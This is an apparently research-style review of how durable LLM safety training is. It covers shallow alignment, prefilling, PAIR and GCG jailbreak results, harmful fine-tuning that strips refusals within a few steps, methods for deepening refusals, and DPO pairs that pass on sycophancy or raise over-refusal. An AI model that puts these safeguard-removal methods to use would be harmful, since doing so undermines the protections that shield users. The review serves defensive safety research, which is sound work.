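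FRPO and GRPO produced equally safe models when used to train Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. After further training on general instructions or GSM8K, the FRPO models refused more harmful requests than the GRPO models. Mistral reached 56.2% on GSM8K with FRPO and 55.5% with GRPO, so the FRPO models hadn't simply learned less from the new data.

In an experiment on mathematics, GRPO and FRPO both brought a Qwen model to 73.0% on MATH-500. After fine-tuning on code, the GRPO model scored 42.3% and the best FRPO model 64.5%, while the two did almost equally well on a coding test. Stronger protection wasn't always better, since the FRPO model with the smallest λ, which gives the strongest protection, scored only 54.6% on MATH-500.

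FRPO and GRPO both sample responses from the current model, so the source of the responses can't explain why one lasted longer, and the training objective evidently matters a good deal. But all the later training in the safety experiments used benign data, and FRPO provides no strict guarantee even for that. In the theory, the KL budget covers a whole response, but the researchers chose λ using divergences of 0.02 to 0.3 per token. Over 100 tokens, 0.3 per token adds up to 30, which is enough to make a model always comply even if it originally did so once in a trillion attempts. Ordinary fine-tuning is clearly much less damaging than this worst case.

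### Is a small change easy to reverse?

The worry about low-perplexity data relies on a chain of claims:

1. Training on likely responses changes the model only slightly.
2. The trained model therefore remains close to the less safe reference model.
3. A shorter distance takes less training to reverse.
4. Later fine-tuning pushes the model back in that direction.

Likely responses usually do produce smaller changes in the model's outputs, but not always in its weights, as Gemma's training on rephrased answers showed.

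Even where the model stays closer to the reference, the difference in distance may have little to do with safety. In ThinkSafe's formula, another model's safe responses add distance only through their different wording and choice of refusals. Someone who wants the model to comply again has to reverse the change from complying to refusing, but can leave the new writing style in place. A model that has moved further from the reference may therefore be no harder to make compliant again.

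Whether later training pushes towards compliance depends on the data. Harmful examples obviously do, but it is much less clear why mathematics problems should.

### The compression account

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a general reason for models to revert. It treats a language model as a compressor, since text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to encode. A model with limited capacity compresses its training data best overall by giving priority to the largest dataset, the pretraining data.

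Their theorem concerns a large pretraining set D₁, a much smaller alignment set D₂ and a still smaller set of new data D₃. As D₃ grows, the model compresses both older sets less well, but its compression of D₂ worsens faster by a factor of roughly |D₁|/|D₂|. If the pretraining set is a million times larger than the alignment set, compression of the alignment data worsens about a million times as fast. The researchers compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further under the same force.

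The theorem treats the model as if it had trained on all three datasets together, so it does not account for the order of training. It also assumes that the pretraining and alignment data have distinct, independent distributions, which fits low-perplexity data poorly. The formula does not include perplexity, so it predicts that two alignment sets of the same size would be equally fragile whatever their perplexity.

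To test for what they call resistance, Ji and colleagues saved three successive checkpoints while fine-tuning a model and collected responses from each. They then trained each checkpoint on the responses of the other two. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's responses gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. The differences on safety data ranged from 0.0007 to 0.043.

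A lower loss doesn't have to mean going backwards is easier. If the earlier checkpoints produced less varied responses, the loss would be lower even at the same KL divergence. Measuring each checkpoint's loss on its own responses would help separate the two explanations.

In the rebound experiments, the researchers trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples were safer at first, but during the unsafe training they lost their safety faster and ended up less safe than models trained on fewer. The researchers saw the same pattern with positive and negative film reviews. The decline then slowed, which they attribute to the models having nearly returned to their pretrained behaviour.

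The models with the least safety training kept more of their safety, which is almost the opposite of what one would expect if small changes were the easiest to reverse. This result also fits poorly with the spring formula, in which a larger alignment set makes a stiffer spring. The experiment varied the amount of safety data but not its likelihood, so it can't show whether low-perplexity data makes alignment more or less durable.

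Ji and colleagues also found a faster initial decline in larger Qwen models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. But Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on GSM8K and reported that the larger ones kept more safety at the same KL divergence. The results might differ because the later training was unsafe in Ji and colleagues' study and benign in Sabbaghi and colleagues'.

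### A smaller move that is harder to undo

A model with two weights illustrates how safety training can take longer to reverse even when it moves the weights a shorter distance. The model's tendency to refuse is s = w₁ · w₂. It refuses when s is 1 and complies when s is near 0. The reference model has weights (1, 0), which gives s = 0. One kind of safety training moves the weights to (1, 1), a distance of 1, and another moves them to (4, 0.25), a distance of 3.01. Both trained models have s = 1, so they have identical outputs and the same KL divergence from the reference.

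Now someone trains each model to comply by minimising ½ · s² with a learning rate of 0.01. Each step reduces w₁ by 0.01 · s · w₂ and w₂ by 0.01 · s · w₁, so s shrinks by a fraction of about

0.01 · (w₁² + w₂²)

At (4, 0.25), s shrinks by 16% per step and falls below 0.1 after 14 steps. At (1, 1), it shrinks by 2% per step, and this rate falls as both weights shrink, so s takes about 450 steps to fall below 0.1. The smaller move lasts over 30 times as long because the loss surface is less steep there. Ordinary gradient descent from (1, 0) would end much nearer to (1, 1) than to (4, 0.25), so the example shows that a smaller move can last longer, but not how often this happens. Other loss surfaces would make the smaller move easier to undo.

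Curvature plays a similar role in more general results. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proves an upper limit on how long unlearning can delay a model from relearning forgotten material. The limit depends on the model's loss on that material and on the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, with no separate term for how far the weights moved. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum, which language models don't have.

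Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, use curvature to explain why benign fine-tuning can damage safety. For a small weight change Δθ, the loss of safety is approximately

½ · Δθᵀ F Δθ

where the Fisher information matrix F measures how sensitive the model's safe behaviour is to each direction of change. A move of 1 in a direction with curvature 0.01 costs 0.005, while a move of 0.1 in a direction with curvature 100 costs 0.5. If only a few directions are sensitive, a random change to billions of weights should almost entirely miss them.

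But fine-tuning updates aren't random. Springer and colleagues argue that these updates may avoid the sensitive directions at first and then bend towards them, because the gradient of the new task changes as the weights move. Under their conditions, movement in the sensitive directions grows at least as fast as the square of training time. The loss of safety depends on the square of that movement, so it grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, and doubling the training time multiplies this lower bound by 16. The result applies early in training and assumes that the original model had already learned the safe behaviour perfectly.

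Researchers do not all agree that safety training produces steep surfaces. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that alignment makes the surface for safe behaviour flatter than in the base model. Benign fine-tuning then makes it steep again in the late layers and disrupts the link there between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. A surface could be flatter overall and still have a few sensitive directions, so both accounts may be partly right. Neither compares low-perplexity with high-perplexity safety data.

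### What predicts recovery after unlearning

Unlearning research directly tests whether weight distance matters. Researchers try to remove particular knowledge from a model, then fine-tune the model to see whether the knowledge returns. Siddiqui and colleagues proposed in 2025 that unlearning lasts longer when the weights move further. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 30 models that had unlearned facts about invented authors, using five methods.

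After fine-tuning on both forgotten and retained material, models whose weights had moved further recovered somewhat less, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlation was −0.36, and it shrank to −0.10 when the researchers excluded the pruning method they had designed. In one comparison on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a method that moved the weights by 1.5 allowed about half as much recovery as one that moved them by 192.

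Chen and colleagues' own measure, the Forget–Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), correlated with recovery at −0.78, or −0.74 without their pruning method. FRAG is high when the changes fall on weights that matter more for the forgotten material than for the rest. The reasoning is that a weight's gradient is proportional to the activity of its input. If that input is active only on forgotten material, fine-tuning on other material will hardly move the weight, and the change will last. FRAG distinguishes targeted edits from diffuse ones better than it ranks diffuse edits, which are the kind ordinary training tends to produce.

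Recovery can also be low for reasons unrelated to durable unlearning. When Chen and colleagues added random noise to a model, its weights moved about as far as under their pruning method. The model showed no recovery, but it had hardly forgotten anything. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes models that recovered little because their general abilities had collapsed. Across the paper's 11 models, larger changes specific to the target material were associated with more recovery (correlation 0.65), which again counts against a simple rule that larger changes last longer.

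*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning can quickly undo many unlearning methods, but unlearning is only an analogy for refusal. Unlearning is supposed to remove knowledge, whereas a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still contain that knowledge. Getting it to comply again requires changing only whether it answers, which could take far less training than teaching it the facts again. Pruning also differs from safety training because it sets chosen weights to zero, while safety training usually makes small changes to many weights.

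The reasoning behind FRAG might still apply to refusals. If safety training mostly changed weights that are active only on harmful requests, later training on mathematics would barely change those weights. Training on harmful examples would activate them, so refusals could survive benign fine-tuning but break easily under harmful fine-tuning.

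## How far into a response the training reaches

Low-perplexity data could plausibly make alignment shallower. When the model already assigns high probability to a refusal, few of the refusal's tokens change the model much during training, and those few tend to come early.

### Where safety training changes a model

The main evidence that alignment is often shallow comes from Qi and colleagues. They took 330 harmful requests and got a harmful answer to each from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. They then ran these answers through a safety-trained model and its untrained base model, and measured the KL divergence between the two models' predictions at each token. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. The safety-trained model predicted the next token much as the base model did once it was well into a harmful answer.

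A second test showed that a base model can look safe if its responses begin with a refusal. Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers forced its responses to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, and for Gemma it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining had already taught both models what usually follows an apology, so safety training could succeed on ordinary tests by making only the apology likely. Llama-2-7B-Chat, the safety-trained version, began 96.1% of its responses to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

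The shortcut fails under a prefilling attack. With the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer already in place, the attack success rate against Llama-2-7B-Chat was 42.1%, and with 40 tokens it was 57.0%. Qi and colleagues attribute this to a lack of training examples in which a response begins with part of a harmful answer and then turns into a refusal. People don't naturally write such examples. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses, and a model that has learned to open with an apology almost never produces a harmful opening to be penalised for.

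### Why later tokens change little

Even a full-length refusal may teach the model mainly how to begin. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain this with the gradient on each token. Once a response has started with "I cannot", the base model already gives the rest of the refusal a high probability, and likely targets produce small gradients. They prove that if the base model gives every later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at those positions is smaller than

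C · √(2ε)

where C limits how strongly the weights can affect the scores. With ε = 0.01, this is 0.14 · C.

Real refusals are less predictable than the theorem assumes. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to refusals and harmful answers for 256 requests. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens, but only to around 0.5. With ε = 0.5, the limit is C, so the theorem no longer guarantees any reduction. The gradient on the target's score is then −0.5, about half as large as for a very unlikely token. Each later token contributes less to training than an early one, but there are many more later tokens. Self-generated data should fit the theorem better, although even ThinkSafe's perplexity of 1.55 corresponds to a typical probability of only 0.65.

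Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* that gradients weaken later in a response because of the tokens' position, not their likelihood. In their account, later tokens depend on a longer context, while early tokens affect everything that follows. In Llama 3.1 8B, the KL divergence between the aligned and base models fell from about 1.8 at the start of a response to about 0.5 later.

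An unlikely token late in a response should still have a large gradient if likelihood is the cause, but a weak one if position is. Training models to recover from harmful openings comes close to testing this, and the results favour likelihood. A few hundred examples were enough to teach Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse up to 100 tokens into an answer.

Bach and colleagues also changed how the aligned model generates text. At each step, they lowered the scores of tokens that the base model preferred more strongly than the aligned model did. This cut the ASR after a four-token harmful opening from 47.5% to 0.2%. On harmful requests, the divergence from the base model rose to between 6 and 10 throughout the response, but accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 68.0% to 66.8%. A model can evidently diverge far from its base on harmful requests without losing much ability elsewhere.

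### Recoveries from a harmful opening

To make alignment deeper, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on what they call safety recovery examples. In one, the user asks how to build a bomb, and the response begins "Step 1: Gather phosphorus" before breaking off into "I cannot fulfill your request." The loss is

−log p(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ)

where x is the request, h₁ to hₖ are the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and r is the refusal. The harmful tokens are only context, so the model doesn't learn to write them. Half the time k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100.

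The safety data covered only 256 requests. The researchers mixed it with ordinary instructions and the model's own answers to them, to keep its other behaviour the same. After training, the ASR with 5 prefilled tokens fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with 40 tokens from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training helped less against GCG, an attack that searches for a string of text to add to the request. GCG's success rate on the same requests fell from 36.5% to 18.4%.

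Recoveries should have a high perplexity under the reference model, at least where the response switches from a harmful answer to a refusal. This is an inference, because none of these studies reports the perplexity of recoveries. Lyu and colleagues measured refusals and harmful answers separately, but not the switch. Qi and colleagues note that the text of recoveries is "not even coherent in natural language" and that models are unlikely to produce it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect evidence. The study placed 500 tokens of a harmful answer in the response of Gemma-2-9B-IT, a safety-trained model. On four sets of requests, the model refused within the next 50 tokens at most 1.3% of the time.

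As with ordinary refusals, a perplexity cut-off would tend to drop short recoveries and keep long ones. Llama-2-7B-Chat itself wrote the refusals in the recovery data, so it could probably predict their wording easily once the refusal had begun. Suppose the first token of a refusal has a probability of one in a million and the rest have a perplexity of 1.2. A 10-token refusal then has a perplexity of 4.7, while a 325-token refusal, as long as one that Qi and colleagues quote from Llama, has a perplexity of 1.25. Including the harmful opening in the calculation would raise the perplexity, because a reference model that usually refuses would assign that opening a low probability too.

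Self-generated data will seldom contain recoveries, in which a response starts harmfully and then turns to a refusal. But developers can place the harmful opening in the response themselves and let the model write only the refusal, possibly with a temporary instruction. The model would then be trained only on text it wrote, although the first token of the refusal could still be very unlikely once the instruction was removed.

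### Five unlikely tokens in a long response

A long response can hide several decisive tokens as easily as one. Take a 500-token response with a perplexity of 1.55, the same as ThinkSafe's data, and suppose that five of its tokens have a probability of only 0.01. The other 495 tokens then have a perplexity of about 1.49, because

(495 · log 1.486 + 5 · log 100) / 500 ≈ log 1.55

The five tokens raise the perplexity by only 0.06. If the remaining tokens stayed equally predictable, it would take 36 tokens with a probability of 0.01 each to push the perplexity above 2. So even with a strict cut-off, a rule that selects whole responses could keep all the tokens that turn the model towards refusing.

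Masking tokens with a probability below 0.4, the threshold that worked well for programming and mathematics, would exclude all five of these tokens from the loss. The model would then practise continuing refusals without learning to start them. Masking did little harm in those experiments, perhaps because a few tokens don't determine whether a program works in the way they determine whether a model complies.

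Keeping the five tokens doesn't guarantee that they have much influence. If the other 495 each have a probability of 0.67, the gradient on each of the five is about three times as large as on each of the others. But the five together supply only about 3% of the total gradient, and the rest mostly reinforces phrasing.

### Correcting the model's own responses

Fu and colleagues designed their method, OPSA, partly to avoid this dilution. It is the on-policy self-distillation described at the start of the report. If p is the model being trained, p₀ the frozen copy and c the instruction that only the copy sees, the loss for a request x is

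L = E Σₜ D( p₀(· | c, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ p(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

The average is over responses y that p writes during training. In the main experiments, the researchers used an equal mix of this divergence and its reverse. For harmful requests, the frozen copy receives an instruction that its "only allowed action is to refuse", and for harmless ones it receives an instruction to give a complete and helpful answer. As with other training on a temporary instruction, the updates concentrate on the tokens whose predictions the instruction changes.

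OPSA depends on an instruction that makes the frozen copy behave safely. To choose one, the researchers had GPT-5.5 write 30 candidates and measured each one's "teacher flip rate", the share of harmful requests on which the instruction changes the model's response from unsafe to safe. They then trained three small models with three of the instructions. Qwen3-0.6B gave harmful answers to 73% of HarmBench requests after training with an instruction whose flip rate was 11%, and to 5% after training with one whose flip rate was 77.5%.

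In all three models, harmful behaviour was less common when the flip rate was higher. With only three instructions, a perfect ordering would occur by chance one time in six for any one model, so the pattern is suggestive but not precise. Fu and colleagues also report that over-refusal did not rise correspondingly, but their averages are higher for the strongest instruction than for the weakest. Qwen3-0.6B refused 0.3% of ordinary harmless requests with the weakest instruction and 23.5% with the strongest. Over-refusal varied a lot with the amount of harmless training data, so developers may be able to control it.

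The main comparison was between OPSA and ThinkSafe-style training, which trains the model on a fixed set of its own filtered refusals. Both methods used the same pool of 40,000 requests and updated all the weights. Averaged over five models, OPSA scored 4.00 points higher on a combined measure of harmful answers and over-refusal, and 3.04 points higher on reasoning. The safety gain ranged from 8.85 points on R1-Distill-1.5B to 0.30 on Qwen3-8B, which had little room to improve. Most of the reasoning gain came from science questions and the coding test HumanEval, where OPSA's advantage averaged 8.66 points. On the two mathematics tests, the advantage was only about 1 point. Three of the five models still reasoned slightly or moderately worse than before safety training.

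It's hard to say how much of the improvement comes from on-policy sampling, because OPSA also uses the frozen copy's full distribution at each token, instructs that copy on harmless requests, and needs no filter. When Lee and colleagues gave ThinkSafe a full KL loss on harmless requests while keeping its fixed data, both safety and reasoning improved on Qwen3-0.6B. Using the full distribution therefore probably accounts for part of OPSA's advantage.

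### Does early mean weak?

If safety training is weak because it affects mainly the early tokens, OPSA should be vulnerable to prefilling. Fu and colleagues measured where the added safety instruction changed Qwen3-0.6B's predictions across 500 responses it wrote to harmful requests before training. The differences peaked within the first 10 tokens and declined after about 30. They were especially large at words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Here", and at formatting marks. After training, the OPSA model matched the instructed copy more closely at these points than the ThinkSafe-style model did. This is expected, since OPSA trains the model to match that copy, but it confirms that much of the correction happens early.

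The prefilling results are still very good. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on 159 HarmBench requests and includes PAIR for contrast. In PAIR, another model repeatedly rewrites the request in response to the target model's answers.

| Model | Prefilling, before | Prefilling, ThinkSafe-style | Prefilling, OPSA | PAIR, before | PAIR, ThinkSafe-style | PAIR, OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
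| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.2% | 5.7% | 2.3% | 49.5% | 25.8% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 41.3% | 22.0% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 29.8% | 8.6% | 12.8% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 53.2% | 14.3% | 3.6% | 48.8% | 34.8% | 25.8% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 26.6% | 8.2% | 0.4% | 44.4% | 18.0% | 20.5% |

OPSA beat ThinkSafe-style training against prefilling on every model. It did better against PAIR on two models and worse on three. Against human-written jailbreak prompts, it did better on the Qwen3 models but had a higher attack success rate on both R1-Distill models, including 20.9% against 10.8% on the larger one. A model that can resist a harmful prefilled opening evidently may still fail to recognise a disguised request.

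So early changes can protect a model against prefilling, which means their position can't be the whole problem. A better explanation is that ordinary safety data covers the early tokens only in responses that begin well. Before training, Qwen3-0.6B gave harmful answers to 83% of HarmBench requests, so OPSA's first batches must have contained many harmful openings. The frozen copy supplied a correction after each one, much as a recovery example does. This explanation is plausible but untested, and one test would be to exclude from OPSA's loss every token that follows a harmful opening.

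The ThinkSafe-style results are harder to reconcile with the idea that self-generated refusals produce shallow alignment. That data contained finished refusals and no deliberate recoveries, yet training on it cut Qwen3-0.6B's prefilling ASR from 51.2% to 5.7%. All five models are reasoning models, and perhaps learning to reason about whether a request is harmful helps them refuse even after a harmful opening. The averages don't show how well either method works as the harmful opening gets longer.

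*ShallowDefend* (2026) deliberately keeps the safety training concentrated near the start of the response. Its model writes an assessment of the user's intent and a decision before it answers, and its predictions differ most from the base model's there. That decision then largely determines the rest of the response. An attacker who could prefill a false decision might get past this defence, so its strength may depend on who controls that part of the response.

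Lyu and colleagues think safety training should focus on recovering from a harmful phrase wherever it appears, rather than on depth. Their attack inserts a short harmful phrase, such as "To make a bomb, you can", at a random point in a refusal. The model may then continue from the phrase and comply, even after many tokens of refusing, so safety that extends deep into a refusal doesn't necessarily help. They trained on the most damaging of several random insertions, which improved resistance to the attack.

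### Fewer tokens, shorter responses

Correcting the model's own responses works less well as those responses get longer. In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) had the untrained model start a response and the instructed copy finish it. The longer the unsafe opening, the less often the copy brought the response back to safety. Late in a harmful response, the copy may therefore be teaching the model to continue it.

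Training Qwen3-1.7B on only the first 32 tokens of each response raised the share of harmful requests it handled safely from 54.4% to 80.3%. Training on 512 tokens raised it to 85.1%, but training on 1,024 raised it only to 82.8%. An adaptive schedule did best, at 86.1%. It started with 128 tokens and moved to 1,024 after 50 steps, once the copy could rescue at least 75% of responses at that length. Most of the gain thus came from the first 32 tokens, although longer responses helped when the corrections were reliable.

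Even within that range, many of the large differences between the model and its instructed copy have little to do with safety. Liu and colleagues found that about 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the KL divergence, and that 71% of those tokens reflected grammar, confidence or task wording. EOPSA uses word lists to keep only tokens where the copy turns towards refusing, considers the user's intent or mentions a risk, which leaves about 7 tokens per response instead of 654. With EOPSA, Qwen3-1.7B's safety score rose to 91.2%, compared with 88.7% for OPSA and 83.5% for the same self-distillation without the filter or schedule. Its reasoning score was 61.7%, compared with 62.8% before training and 59.9% after OPSA.

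In the most informative comparison for perplexity, responses were fixed at 128 tokens and training used about 2% of those tokens. The safety score was 80.4% when the tokens were chosen at random, 85.3% when they were those with the highest divergence, and 90.0% when they came from the word lists. A token's divergence is therefore an imperfect guide to its importance for safety. Its probability under the reference model is likely to be an imperfect guide too, because an unlikely token may be a refusal or just an unusual way to begin a sentence.

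EOPSA's results may be a little optimistic, since the researchers chose the best checkpoint for the final evaluation. They also found that Qwen3-4B was more vulnerable to GCG after OPSA. The model resisted 79 of 100 attacks before safety training, 88 after ThinkSafe, 83 after EOPSA and only 63 after OPSA. In this version of GCG, the added text is meant to make the model start complying before it reasons, so OPSA's strength against prefilling didn't carry over to another attack on the start of the response.

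Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, restrict training to part of the vocabulary instead of part of the response. Their teacher has no extra instruction. They compare the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusal, and add it to the activations at every token. They then identify the 50 vocabulary items that this promotes most consistently. With S as that set, q as the teacher and p as the model being trained, the loss at each position is

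Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) ), for v in S

This loss includes only some of the terms of a KL divergence, which changes its minimum. Each term is smallest when p(v) = q(v)/e, so the loss pulls the model towards about 37% of the teacher's probability for each item. That may help, because the teacher refuses harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so a model that copied it fully would be useless.

SafeSteer needed only 100 harmful requests and no general data. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average attack success rate over seven tests fell from 4.59% to 1.48%, and the average capability score went from 68.9% to 69.2%. On Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate fell only from 3.75% to 3.54%. Both models were already fairly safe, so the results don't show whether such a narrow update could teach refusal to a model that usually complies.

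### Deep safety that later training undoes

Training on recoveries makes alignment deeper, but doesn't necessarily make it last. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Gemma-2-9B-IT that had learned to refuse partway through harmful answers. It refused about 90% of the time when its answer began with 100 harmful tokens. They then fine-tuned it with a low-rank adapter on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. After 50 steps, it refused about 10% of the time at the same depth.

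The deeply aligned Gemma's safety training also had limited depth before the fine-tuning. With 500 harmful tokens already in the response, the model refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests. It refused far more often than the ordinary version, but much less often than it did with 100 tokens.

The rapid loss seems to conflict with Qi and colleagues' finding that recovery training made Llama-2-7B-Chat more durable under benign fine-tuning. But they measured durability with plain harmful requests, whereas Zhang and colleagues used long harmful openings. A model could keep refusing at the start of a response while losing its newer ability to recover later, and plain requests would not reveal that loss. The base models and training settings also differed, so this is only one possible explanation.

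Refusals at the start of a response can survive later fine-tuning much better if that training barely changes the model's predictions for the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and within six steps its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. Predictions for the first few tokens changed most, because the original model assigned very low probability to the harmful openings, which produced large gradients. With a loss that strongly limited changes to the first five tokens, the same attack ended at a 4.6% success rate instead of 88.9%. Whoever runs the fine-tuning has to apply this loss, so a company that offers fine-tuning as a service can use it, but it can't be enforced on a model whose weights anyone can download.

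Benign data can cause a milder version of the same problem. Llama-2-7B-Chat tends to open with a phrase like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while many task datasets go straight to the answer, so their first tokens are unlikely under the model and produce large gradients. Fine-tuning on a summarisation dataset raised the ASR from 1.5% to 23.4%, and most of the damage came in the first 10 steps. Raising the learning rate gradually over those steps kept the final ASR to 3.8%. The same precaution made no difference with harmful examples, where the ASR was still 89.4%.

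Fine-tuning may also suppress a model's refusals without removing its ability to recognise harm. Chat models mark the start of each of their turns with a few special tokens. Zhang and colleagues inserted these tokens in the middle of a harmful response and trained a simple linear classifier on the model's activations at that point. After Gemma was fine-tuned on benign data for 1,000 steps, the classifier still caught over 99% of responses with 100-token harmful openings. Inserting the tokens also made Claude Sonnet 4 refuse over 95% of the time after a 500-token opening. Without them, it refused less than 25% of the time after only 100 tokens. The model's tendency to refuse at the start of a turn was enough to stop a harmful answer midway when the tokens were inserted.

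## When data from other models teaches style

A model's own refusals may be too familiar to teach it much, but unfamiliar refusals may mainly teach it to recognize a writing style. If one writer produces the good responses and another produces the bad ones, a model can meet its training objective by learning to tell the writers apart, and may learn little about harm. The best evidence comes from training on pairs of responses, where the objective depends only on how the two texts differ.

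### Preference pairs and their authors

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on two responses to the same request, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". With y⁺ as the chosen response and y⁻ as the rejected one, the loss is

L = −log σ(β · m), where m = log( p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x) )

Here p is the model in training, p₀ is the reference model, σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β is a constant, often 0.1. The margin m measures how far training has raised the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. It starts at zero, so every pair begins with a loss of log 2, or 0.69. The gradient is proportional to σ(−βm), so a pair has less influence as its margin grows.

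A difference in style can produce a large margin through small changes in the probability of many tokens, none of which need be relevant to whether the model should refuse. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses each have 200 tokens, and training makes each chosen token 13% more likely and each rejected token 12% less likely. The margin is then about 50, the loss is 0.007, and the pair's gradient has fallen to about 1% of its initial strength.

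*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) considers the case where one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. The reward that best explains such labels is log( p_C(y) / p_R(y) ), where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the response's probabilities under the chosen and rejected models. If the chosen model refuses 95% of harmful requests and the rejected model refuses 80%, refusing instead of complying adds log(0.95/0.80) − log(0.05/0.20), or 1.56, to the reward. If the models' wording differs by a KL divergence of 0.5 per token, the wording of a 200-token response from the chosen model adds about 100.

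Their experiments measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. OLMo-3-7B did so about 12% of the time before DPO. After DPO with responses from Qwen3-32B as chosen and from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B as rejected, the rate was 35%. With the labels swapped, it was only 0.6%. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 conversations in the wider dataset included a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in. DPO evidently passed on a habit of the model that wrote the responses, through text that seemed unrelated to that habit. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did, so this risk seems greater when training contrasts responses from two models.

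### Seven sources of safety pairs

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how the source of preference pairs affects safety. They used six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They first gave each model ordinary fine-tuning on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples, then applied DPO using 10,000 requests from the SafeRLHF safety dataset. They kept the requests the same and varied the source of the responses. To measure ASR, they had GPT-4o score responses to 100 harmful requests from AdvBench on a scale from 1 to 5, and counted only a 5 as a successful attack.

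| Source of the pairs | What decided the labels | Average ASR | Range over six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's preferred answer against the model's own | Author | 56.5% | 31–69% |
| Larger open model's answer against the model's own | Author | 54.8% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o's answer against the model's own | Author | 53.8% | 30–66% |
| Pool of six models of similar size | Reward model | 28.3% | 3–45% |
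| Original SafeRLHF pairs | People | 25.7% | 4–41% |
| Pool of eleven models, including GPT-4o | Reward model | 22.2% | 4–39% |
| The model's own answers only | Reward model | 14.3% | 1–29% |

Pairs drawn only from the model itself gave the lowest ASR on all six models. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with requests from another dataset.

The three worst sources also share a labelling rule, which makes the result harder to interpret. They label each answer by which model wrote it, so the model's own answer is always the rejected one, even if it is a good refusal. These models had already had safety training, so some of their answers presumably were refusals, and DPO then made those refusals less likely. Among the sources that a reward model labelled, which avoid this problem, the model's own pairs beat the six-model pool by 14 points and the eleven-model pool by 8. With 100 requests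 per model, the advantage over the larger pool is clear only for the two Llama models. Labelling by author therefore probably did more damage than unfamiliar text.

The original SafeRLHF pairs support the same conclusion. Both responses came from models derived from Alpaca, so neither was in the trained model's own style, yet training on these pairs resulted in less than half the ASR of training on the GPT-4o pairs. Apparently, unfamiliar text need not do much harm if the chosen and rejected responses are unfamiliar in the same way.

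Wang and colleagues also report an older measure of ASR, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. On that measure, ASR averages 54% with the model's own pairs and 36% with the eleven-model pool, the reverse of the ranking from GPT-4o's judgments. A Llama-2-7B trained on its own pairs declined one request by calling it "not appropriate for this platform", which a search for stock phrases could easily miss. GPT-4o's judgments are more credible here, but the disagreement shows that style can distort safety tests as well as safety training.

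The sources hardly differed in general ability, with at most 2 points between their average scores on five tests. But those scores come from separate models trained on general preference pairs, so they don't measure the safety tax of the safety pairs.

### Did the models learn a shortcut?

Wang and colleagues think the models trained on GPT-4o's answers learned superficial features of the text. Training loss on the pairs with GPT-4o's answers fell almost to zero within the first few steps, whereas loss on the model's own pairs declined slowly. A simple linear classifier could also separate GPT-4o's chosen answers from the rejected ones with almost no overlap, but its scores overlapped a good deal when the model had written both.

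This evidence is suggestive, but an ideal safety dataset could look much the same. If every chosen response were a clear refusal and every rejected one clear compliance, a classifier would separate them easily and the loss would fall fast. Easy separation shows that a simple rule exists, but not which rule. The high ASR makes style the likelier candidate, and the researchers tried to find the feature responsible. The ASR was 51% with the dataset's preferred answers. It was 49% after they matched the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses, 60% after they removed stray formatting marks, and 53% when they paired only responses that were equally relevant to the request. None of these changes lowered the ASR much, so the shortcut remains an inference.

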